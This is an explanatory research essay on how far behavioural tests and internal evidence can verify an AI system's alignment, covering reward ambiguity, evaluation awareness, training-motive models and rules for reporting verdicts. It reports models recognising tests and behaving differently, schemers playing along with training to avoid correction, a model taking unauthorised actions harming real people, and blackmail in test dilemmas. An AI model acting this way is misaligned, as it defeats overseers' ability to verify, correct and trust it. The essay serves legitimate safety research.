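In Patel and colleagues' own figures, the version without labels was the best classifier but the furthest from the true reward, although they write that it came closest. A classifier only has to put each text on the correct side of a threshold, while the distance also depends on how much better or worse each text is. Training with the failure-aware reward still reduced toxic replies to about 6%, compared with about 9% for the standard method and 4% for the true reward.

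Neither team checked a verdict across the whole class. To do so, an evaluator could draw many reward functions from the distribution in *The Alignment Auditor* and find the verdict for each. Training a new model for every draw would take a lot of computation, but the evaluator could avoid this by using the formula for the best policy. They would sample replies from the original model and weight each one by exp(r(x, y)/λ). The weighted sample approximates how a model trained on that reward function would reply.

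### When a system can recognise a test

These methods assume that a model pursues the same objective in tests as it does in use. Santos-Grueiro studied what happens if the model's behaviour can depend on a signal that it is being tested, such as the style of a prompt. His theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- The candidate explanations include policies that depend on the signal.
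- Two of these candidates behave identically throughout the tests and differently elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no behavioural test of that kind can separate the two candidates. The probability of any test record depends on what the evaluator does and how the system responds. Both candidates respond in the same way, so each possible record is as likely under one as under the other.

The theorem depends mainly on the third assumption. It does not show that such a pair of candidates is likely, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, not as proof that alignment is always impossible to verify. He also trained a small language model that complied when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation but complied less consistently when the signal was only implied.

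In the ask-or-act example, suppose every test carries a recognisable marker. One assistant has the intended rewards, (2, −10), everywhere. Another has those rewards when the marker is present and the rival rewards, (0, 8), when it is absent. The evaluator can identify the rewards exactly by varying the probability of harm, but only for marked decisions. Unmarked decisions never occur in the tests, so any rewards for them would fit the results. This is the masking ambiguity again, and adding more marked environments does not reduce it.

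Santos-Grueiro notes that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that behaviour does not depend on how the evaluator collects the data. He distinguishes two ways this assumption could fail. A system may be fragile and perform worse without some familiar feature of the tests, or it may use that feature to pursue different aims in different settings. Evaluators cannot tell from test records which explanation is correct, and either could lead to high regret in use.

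A further result limits how much behaviour can change. Let V be the largest difference between the probabilities that the system gives to any action, or set of actions, in tests and in use. Let I be the information, measured in natural units, that the signal carries about which setting the system is in. Assuming that the two settings are equally likely,

V ≤ √(2I).

If the signal is right 60% of the time in both settings, I is about 0.020 and V is at most 0.20. An assistant that never acted in the tests could therefore act in up to 20% of similar decisions in use. When acting leads to harm half the time, each decision to act loses 5, so the assistant's regret could reach 1.0. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the evaluator would need to limit the difference between how often the assistant acts in tests and in use to 2 percentage points, which means the signal could be right no more than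 51% of the time.

### How often current models recognise tests

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic checked its own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts that met this standard was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

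To judge whether a model can tell tests from real use, an evaluator needs to know how often it suspects a test in both settings. If a model suspected a test in 90% of tests and 90% of real tasks, its suspicion would carry no information about which setting it was in. If it suspected a test in 90% of tests but only 50% of real tasks, the rate of a behaviour that depended on this suspicion could differ between the two settings by up to 40 percentage points.

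Mistaken beliefs about tests also make misconduct hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network but also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The model may have been willing to harm people, or it may have believed that they were part of the simulation. These explanations combine different rewards with different beliefs, and both predict the model's actions.

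Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. This is evidence that an innocent mistake doesn't fully explain the attacks, although the model's answer to a direct question may not match what it assumed while acting. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

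Good behaviour can have competing explanations too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware of the evaluation.

### Different motives that fit the same training

Training faces the same ambiguity as testing, because it can reinforce a motive only through the behaviour the motive produces. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) ask which motives training would favour. They define a motive as a pattern of computation that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular outcome. A motive gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it.

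They consider a coding agent that earns reward for passing test cases and for a high score from a reward model. Three kinds of motive could produce the behaviour that training reinforces most:

- A "fitness-seeker" wants the reward itself, or something closely tied to gaining influence through training.
- A "schemer" has a long-term goal, and earns reward because surviving training will help it to pursue that goal later.
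- A "kludge" is a patchwork of narrower motives, such as wanting to pass test cases and wanting to please the reward model.

These motives can lead to very different behaviour after training. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a schemer to seek long-term power and a fitness-seeker to keep doing whatever its situation reinforces. A kludge might behave much as it did in training, depending on its parts.

The intended motive may not be among those that training favours most. If some test cases contain errors, an agent that wants to write correct code gets less reward than one that wants to pass every test. However, training rarely produces the highest-scoring behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that many current models probably never exploit certain flaws in their rewards, because they never tried to during training. A model may therefore have the intended motive even if another motive would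 score higher.

Mallen and Shlegeris use prior considerations to judge which motive is more likely. A single general motive may be simpler to represent than a patchwork, and many possible long-term goals would make a system scheme, but training may favour motives that require less reasoning. One reader objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which goals neural networks tend to learn. The same objection applies to counting reward functions in an equivalence class, so the fact that most members support a verdict does not make it likely.

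Another reader doubted that the three categories reveal much about alignment, since each could lead to good or bad conduct. A schemer, for example, might play along with training to protect good values. The post's author replied that schemers are still far more dangerous on the whole, and that even one with good values would be a concern because it would resist correction. Other readers pointed out that a capable system might reflect on its motives and change them. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model would be of little use if motives depended heavily on the order of events in training.

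Their definition of a motive, like the log-policy reward, is broad enough to cover any behaviour. They regard this as an advantage because it lets them describe habits and goals in the same framework. But it means an evaluator has to compare what different motives predict in new situations.

One such comparison is an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeking model should accept. A schemer seeking deployment should refuse, since accepting would lead the developers to retrain it. But a model with the intended motive should also refuse, so the test can expose a reward-seeker but can't distinguish a schemer from an aligned system.

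### Training on cases like the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which better test results did not mean better behaviour elsewhere. They placed versions of Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before any extra training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time. The table shows the misbehaviour rate after different kinds of training and the amount of text used, in tokens (words or parts of words).

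| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The models in the last two rows scored about the same on the dilemmas, so an evaluator who knew only those scores could not have told them apart. But they were not equally well behaved. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, although its training data looked much less like the test.

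Kutasov and colleagues report a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

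Training on the test therefore leaves the ambiguity in place and also removes evidence of a problem, because a model that would have failed now passes. Kutasov and colleagues saw another sign of narrow learning in the original Sonnet 4, which misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, even though the name made no difference to what was right or wrong.

The audits also cover a limited range of situations, so they may have missed faults in the advice-trained model. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that most of their experiments used small and medium-sized models.

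### Evidence from inside the model

Internal evidence can also narrow the class if it separates candidates that behave identically in the tests. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest removing a pattern from a model, for example by suppressing part of its internal activity, and measuring how much the probabilities of its actions change.

Suppose an assistant almost always asks rather than acts during tests in which acting causes harm half the time. Researchers find the internal activity that represents "this is a test" and suppress it. If the assistant then starts to act, its good conduct probably depended on recognising the test. If nothing changes, either its conduct did not depend on recognising the test or the researchers missed part of the representation. A change could also come from damage to the model, so the researchers would need to check that suppressing unrelated activity does not cause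 a similar change.

Mallen and Shlegeris argue that a model has less control over its internal computations than over its outputs, which makes deliberate deception harder at that level. They also warn that methods that measure these computations can fail by accident, especially if developers train a model until the measurements look right, which would repeat the mistake of training on the test.

Written reasoning is easier to read than internal activity, but it can be misleading, as the invalid justifications that Järviniemi and colleagues found show. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports, from pre-release tests of models, that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

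Interpreting internal activity also requires assumptions. To learn what a pattern represents, researchers need examples for which they already know the answer, and these usually come from situations where behaviour reveals it. They then have to assume that the pattern means the same thing in other situations. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a superficial cue. Inferring reward from internal activity depends on an assumed link between the two, just as inferring it from actions depends on a behavioural model, and the assumed link can be wrong in the same way.

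How much researchers could learn about a system's rewards from internal evidence depends on how the system makes decisions. An assistant might predict the good ending and the harm separately and attach a value to each. Researchers who could read these values might distinguish (2, −10) from (0, 8) without exposing anyone to a higher risk of harm. But if training had only taught the assistant that acting is worth 0.8, there would be no separate values to find.

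A verdict based on regret depends only on how the assistant behaves in use, so finding out whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test may be more valuable than identifying its reward function.

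## Deciding what to report when equivalent rewards disagree

An evaluator may run out of evidence before the explanations of a system's behaviour agree on whether it is aligned. Suppose someone wants to use the noisy assistant in an environment where acting leads to harm half the time, but the evaluator has seen it only where acting leads to harm 10% of the time and cannot test it elsewhere. Its regret in the new environment would be almost 0 if it pursues the intended rewards, 1.34 if it follows a habit and almost 5 if it pursues the rival rewards. With a tolerance of 0.1, the assistant is aligned under the first explanation and misaligned under the other two.

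The table shows what the evaluator would report under four rules. The third rule needs a probability for each explanation, and the table uses 0.6 for the intended rewards, 0.3 for the habit and 0.1 for the rival rewards.

| Rule | Report |
|---|---|
| Require all explanations to agree | Indeterminate at 50% |
| Judge by the worst explanation | Misaligned at 50%, with a regret of up to 5 |
| Weight the explanations by probability | Misaligned at 50%, with an expected regret of 0.90 |
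| Limit the verdict to named environments | Aligned where harm is between 7.4% and 10.8% likely; no verdict at 50% |

The evaluator could also set aside the assistant's rewards and report only which actions it will not take.

### Requiring all explanations to agree

Supervaluationism, a philosophical approach to vague words, uses a similar rule. In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Kit Fine (1975) proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true for every acceptable way of making its words precise. Suppose a blob of paint is on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" is true if the line between the colours falls in one place and false if it falls in another, so the sentence is neither true nor false. "The blob is pink or red" holds wherever the line falls, so that sentence is true.

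In the ask-or-act example, the three explanations take the place of the different ways of drawing the line. The evaluator reports "indeterminate" for the claim "The assistant is aligned when harm is 50% likely" because it is true under one explanation and false under the other two. The claim "The assistant is aligned when harm is 10% likely" is true under all three.

When equivalent reward functions disagree, the assistant may have a particular one and the evaluator does not know which, or there may be no fact about which one it has.

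Fine argued against treating "indefinite" as a third truth value. If a blob is on the border between pink and red, and is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all indefinite. Yet "the blob is pink and red" is false, while "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. The status of a combined sentence therefore depends on how its parts are related, as well as on the status of each part.

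An evaluator who recorded only "indeterminate" for each claim would lose information about how the claims are related. For example, when harm is 50% likely, "the assistant will almost always ask" and "the assistant will almost always act" are both indeterminate, but no explanation makes both true. Publishing the explanations and their predictions along with the verdicts preserves this information.

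"Indeterminate" also differs from "misaligned". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry explains, under supervaluationism, showing that a statement is not true does not show that it is false. Developers and critics therefore cannot treat a failure to establish that a system is aligned, or that it is misaligned, as proof of the opposite.

Critics quoted in the same entry object that supervaluationists must accept "there is a day on which childhood ends", because it is true wherever the line is drawn, while denying that any such sharp boundary exists. An alignment report could mislead readers similarly. If the evaluator had excluded the habit, both remaining explanations would imply that the assistant values asking and acting equally at some probability of harm, 8.3% under the intended rewards and 12.5% under the rival ones. A reader told only that such a probability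 exists might wrongly assume that the evaluator knew its value. Fine later moved to a different theory of vagueness.

In practice, the rule rarely gives a verdict if every equivalent reward function counts. The transfer theorems imply that once the probability of harm moves away from 10%, some reward functions in the unrestricted class strongly favour asking and others strongly favour acting. The verdict is then indeterminate unless so little is at stake that any policy would pass. With a tolerance of 0.1, every policy passes only when the probability of harm is between 7.5% and about 9.2%. In that range, even an assistant that always made the wrong choice would lose at most 0.1, so a verdict of "aligned" gives no information about this assistant.

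Restricting the class of reward functions helps, but the verdict may then depend on where the evaluator draws the boundary. For a perfect optimiser with a reward function in the class, when harm is 11% likely, raising the limit on the size of each reward from 10 to 100 changes the verdict from "aligned" to "indeterminate". Fine discusses a similar problem called higher-order vagueness, where it may itself be vague which cases count as borderline.

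### Judging by the worst explanation

A verdict of "indeterminate" may not help someone who has to decide whether to use the assistant. A cautious evaluator can instead judge the assistant by the explanation that predicts the highest regret. The assistant then passes only if it would pass under every explanation, so the standard for "aligned" is unchanged. However, disagreement between explanations now counts as failure, and the report includes the size of the possible loss.

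The size matters because some disagreements are trivial. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise the requirement of Skalse and colleagues that all the candidate reward functions lead to the same result. They give the example of three actions and two candidates:

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
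| First candidate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second candidate | 1 − Δ | 1 | 0 |

The candidates disagree about which action is best, but if Δ is 0.1, taking the first action loses nothing under the first candidate and only 0.1 under the second. Mixing the first two actions equally loses 0.5 under the first candidate, so when Δ is small it is not the improvement that Lazzati and Metelli say it is. The best mixture takes the first action about 91% of the time and loses about 0.09 under either candidate.

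Their general method starts with a feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the evidence. The user has to choose some output x, such as a policy or an estimate, and a loss L(r, x) measures how bad that choice would be if r were the true reward function. The robust choice is the x with the smallest worst-case loss. That loss is

I = min over x of [max over r of L(r, x)],

where r ranges over the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli call I the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. If it is too high, the user needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

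They developed an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how much better one policy is than another under an unknown reward function. It finds the smallest difference m and the largest difference M that any feasible reward function allows. An estimate x could then be wrong by as much as M − x or x − m, whichever is larger. The midpoint makes these equal, so the algorithm reports

x = (M + m) / 2, with a worst-case error of (M − m) / 2.

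With finite data, the algorithm has to estimate m and M. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the error is at most the uninformativeness plus a small amount ε that the user chooses. The proof requires that some reward function satisfy all the evidence by some margin. Halving ε takes roughly four times as much data, but even unlimited data of the same kind would not reduce the uninformativeness.

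A simulated road illustrates the method. It has three lanes and contains balls, squares and triangles, which a fictional person, Alice, values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, using six pieces of feedback and exact knowledge of the policies and the road. The true answer is 0.39, but the feedback allows anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Because this range includes both negative and positive numbers, the feedback does not establish which policy Alice prefers. The algorithm reports 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, whereas picking an arbitrary feasible reward function has a worst-case error of 1.64.

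An evaluator could estimate the assistant's regret in the same way. Under the three explanations, regret ranges from 0 to 5, so the robust estimate is the midpoint, 2.5, with a worst-case error of 2.5. None of the explanations predicts a regret near 2.5, so the range is more useful to a reader than the midpoint.

The evaluator's problem also differs from Lazzati and Metelli's because they do not know the reward function that determines how good an outcome is, while the evaluator knows the intended reward function and is uncertain about the one that drives the assistant. This difference matters when the class of reward functions is unrestricted. Their second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), shows that the worst-case loss then becomes infinite for every policy unless the user limits the size of the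 rewards. The choice of limit may bias the result, and the worst case is generally hard to compute.

In the ask-or-act example, the assistant's regret cannot exceed 5 when harm is 50% likely, because that is the loss from always acting. But the unrestricted class always contains a reward function that would make the assistant choose the worse action almost every time. The worst-case regret therefore equals the loss from the worst possible policy, which the evaluator could calculate without observing the assistant.

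### Weighting the explanations by probability

A worst-case rule gives a far-fetched explanation as much influence as a likely one. The evaluator can instead multiply each regret by the probability of its explanation and add the results. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected regret is

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.34 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.90.

This is nine times the tolerance, although the explanation with the intended rewards is the most likely.

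The two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose doing without the assistant means a loss of 2 for every decision it would have made. Using it could mean a loss of 5, so someone minimising the worst loss would do without it. Someone minimising the expected loss would use it, because its expected loss is 0.90, which is less than 2.

The verdict depends heavily on the probabilities:

| Intended rewards | Habit | Rival rewards | Expected regret | Verdict |
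|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2.11 | Misaligned |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Misaligned |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.104 | Misaligned |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.07 | Aligned |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Aligned |

The rival rewards could have a probability of at most 2% if the habit were impossible, and the habit could have at most about 7% if the rival rewards were impossible. Moving one percentage point from the habit to the rival rewards can reverse the verdict, as the third and fourth rows show.

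The evaluator cannot get these probabilities from the original observations. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's prior probability by the probability of the data under that explanation. The data are equally probable under equivalent explanations, so the relative probabilities of those explanations never change. If the evaluator started with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, observing a million more decisions at a 10% probability of harm would not change those numbers.

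A prior that looks neutral can still favour one explanation. *The Alignment Auditor* starts from a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with the same spread for every reward weight, to represent the belief that no feature matters more than another. Suppose an evaluator used such a prior, with a standard deviation of 10, for the rewards x and y in the ask-or-act example. The rival pair (0, 8) is closer to zero than the intended pair (2, −10), so its prior density is about 22% higher. Over the whole line of equivalent pairs, the probability that the assistant preferred acting when harm was 50% likely would be about 45%. The assistant's expected regret would be about 2.3.

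A uniform prior has a related problem. In their second paper, Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely than others to be optimal. Suppose an agent can take one reward now or move on and choose between two others, with no penalty or discounting for moving on. If all three rewards are drawn at random from the same range, each is equally likely to be the highest, so moving on is better two-thirds of the time. The prior therefore favours moving on before the observer has seen the agent act.

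Lazzati and Metelli construct priors that make all policies equally likely in the original environment. To choose a policy for a new environment, they average the reward functions that fit the evidence, within a bounded set, and plan with the average. This works because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so its average return over those reward functions equals its return under the average reward function. Their priors remove one source of bias, but the probabilities assigned to reward functions within an equivalence class are still an assumption.

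The evaluator has to work out the assistant's behaviour separately for each reward function and then average the regrets. Averaging the reward functions first can give the wrong answer, because behaviour does not change in proportion to the rewards. Suppose the intended pair (2, −10) and the rival pair (0, 8) are equally likely. Their average, (1, −1), is also in the equivalence class. When harm is 50% likely, acting is worth 0 under this average pair and asking is worth 1. An assistant that pursued the average pair would act only 0.7% of the time and have a regret of 0.03, well within the tolerance. But the expected regret over the two original pairs is 2.5.

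*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) offers a compromise between expected and worst-case loss. Its method, BROIL, balances the expected result against the conditional value at risk, which is the average result across a chosen worst fraction of cases. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the worst 20% of cases are split equally between the rival rewards, with a regret of 5, and the habit, with a regret of 1.34. The average regret in these cases is (5 + 1.34) / 2 = 3.17. An evaluator who weighted this figure and the expected regret equally would report about 2.04. Users can set this balance to suit their aversion to risk, but BROIL still requires a probability for every explanation.

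### Limiting the verdict to named environments

The evaluator may be able to give a firm verdict about a narrower range of conditions. Under all three explanations, the noisy assistant's regret is at most 0.1 whenever harm is between 7.4% and 10.8% likely. The verdict "aligned where harm is between 7.4% and 10.8% likely" is therefore correct whichever explanation is true, and the evaluator doesn't need to assign probabilities to the explanations. The rival rewards set both limits. When harm is 11% likely, for example, an assistant with the rival rewards would act 35% of the time and have a regret of 0.11.

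Santos-Grueiro similarly recommends treating behavioural tests as measurements under specified conditions. The tests can find failures and provide evidence that certain kinds of misconduct do not occur under those conditions, but they cannot certify a commitment to behave well everywhere. If a system may recognise when it is being tested, the report must also state whether the specified conditions include use outside tests.

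*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the loss from choosing policies with a reward function learned from demonstrations. The bound applies to a named set of environments with different transition probabilities. As long as the number of demonstrations per round does not exceed a threshold, the worst loss in the set shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on how many environments the set contains. Outside the set, differences between reward functions that none of the named environments can reveal cause an additional error. In the ask-or-act example, the reward for destroying the user's data would cause such an error if no named environment allowed data loss.

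When a verdict names the environments it covers, alignment becomes a relation between a system, an intended reward function, a tolerance and a set of conditions. The same assistant can be aligned at one company and misaligned at another where acting is more dangerous. Such a verdict doesn't establish whether the assistant is trustworthy in general. This is a problem if conditions change unpredictably, because nobody can check whether the verdict still applies without knowing the current probability of harm.

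The evaluator should also name the conditions before seeing how the system performs in them. Otherwise, after a failure, a developer could keep the verdict "aligned" by removing from the list every environment where the assistant did badly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that if people decide what they intended only after seeing the outcome, they can call almost any harmful consequence unintended.

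### Ruling out actions

An evaluator can sometimes predict part of a system's behaviour without knowing which reward function it has. Suppose the assistant is a perfect optimiser that can also refuse the task, and it always asks when harm is 10% likely. Asking must then give it a higher reward than refusing. If neither reward depends on the probability of harm, this stays true however likely harm is, so the assistant will never refuse. But the evaluator still cannot rule out acting, which is the choice that matters for safety.

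*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) develops a general theory of such predictions. It assumes that a system uses an internal model of cause and effect to choose whatever it expects to produce the most utility. An observer sees the system's decisions, their results and the utility it received. The system is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the original environment. But its beliefs about what would happen if that environment changed may be wrong, and several internal models may fit the same observations.

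A system is weakly predictable after a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision under every internal model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. A developer may need only weak predictability if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

Suppose the change fixes some variable Z at the value z, and utility Y lies between 0 and 1. Let P_d(z) be the share of cases in the original data that had this value when the system chose decision d, and let E_d[Y | z] be the average utility in those cases. If the system has no other information about the case, an observer can rule out decision d′ exactly when some other decision d satisfies

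E_d[Y | z] P_d(z) − (E_d′[Y | z] P_d′(z) + 1 − P_d′(z)) > 0.

The first term is the lowest utility the system could expect from d. It includes the observed results where Z was already z and sets the utility of every other case after the change to 0. The expression in brackets is the highest utility the system could expect from d′, with the utility of every other case set to 1. If the lowest value for d exceeds the highest value for d′, the system will not choose d′.

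The system may also observe a context c, such as a patient's age. Among the cases where it chose d, let a be the share that had both c and z, u the average utility in that share, and b the share where Z had another value. Let a′, u′ and b′ be the same quantities for d′. The condition becomes

ua / (a + b) > (u′a′ + b′) / (a′ + b′).

The denominators include every case where Z had another value, since any of those might have had context c after the change.

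Bellot and colleagues illustrate the result with a medical system that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Success has a utility of 1 and failure has a utility of 0. In the original data, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure, whichever treatment they receive. At that blood pressure, treatment 1 always succeeds and treatment 0 succeeds half the time. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at this level.

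The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0, according to the system's beliefs, is

0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4.

The lowest possible advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 is

0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8.

Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The system might believe that treatment 1 is up to 0.8 better than treatment 0, or up to 0.4 worse. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the original data exactly but lead to opposite choices. In the first, the success rates after the change are 80% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 0. In the second, they are 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0.

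The result depends on how common the new blood pressure level was among the original patients. With the same success rates at that level, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of the original patients had been at it. If 90% had been, the smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 would be 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35. Observing the system in more environments can also narrow the bounds.

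Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can never rule out any decision if the system knows that something about blood pressure will change but the observer has no information about how. The lowest possible advantage is then −1 for every pair of decisions. If the observer and the system both learn that 90% of the new patients have the relevant level of blood pressure, the lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 is at least −0.55, but the bound for treatment 0 is still −1.

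The ambiguity in this example comes entirely from the system's beliefs, because the observer already knows its utility. An evaluator who also has to infer the reward function faces a harder problem. Bellot and colleagues consider a system that pursues its own idea of the patient's health instead of the recorded outcome. Suppose the system's own measure agrees with the record in at least 90% of the cases recorded as successes. One bound then falls from −0.4 to −0.64, and the other from −0.8 to −0.82. With no assumption about how the two measures are related, both bounds fall to −1, and the observer can't rule anything out.
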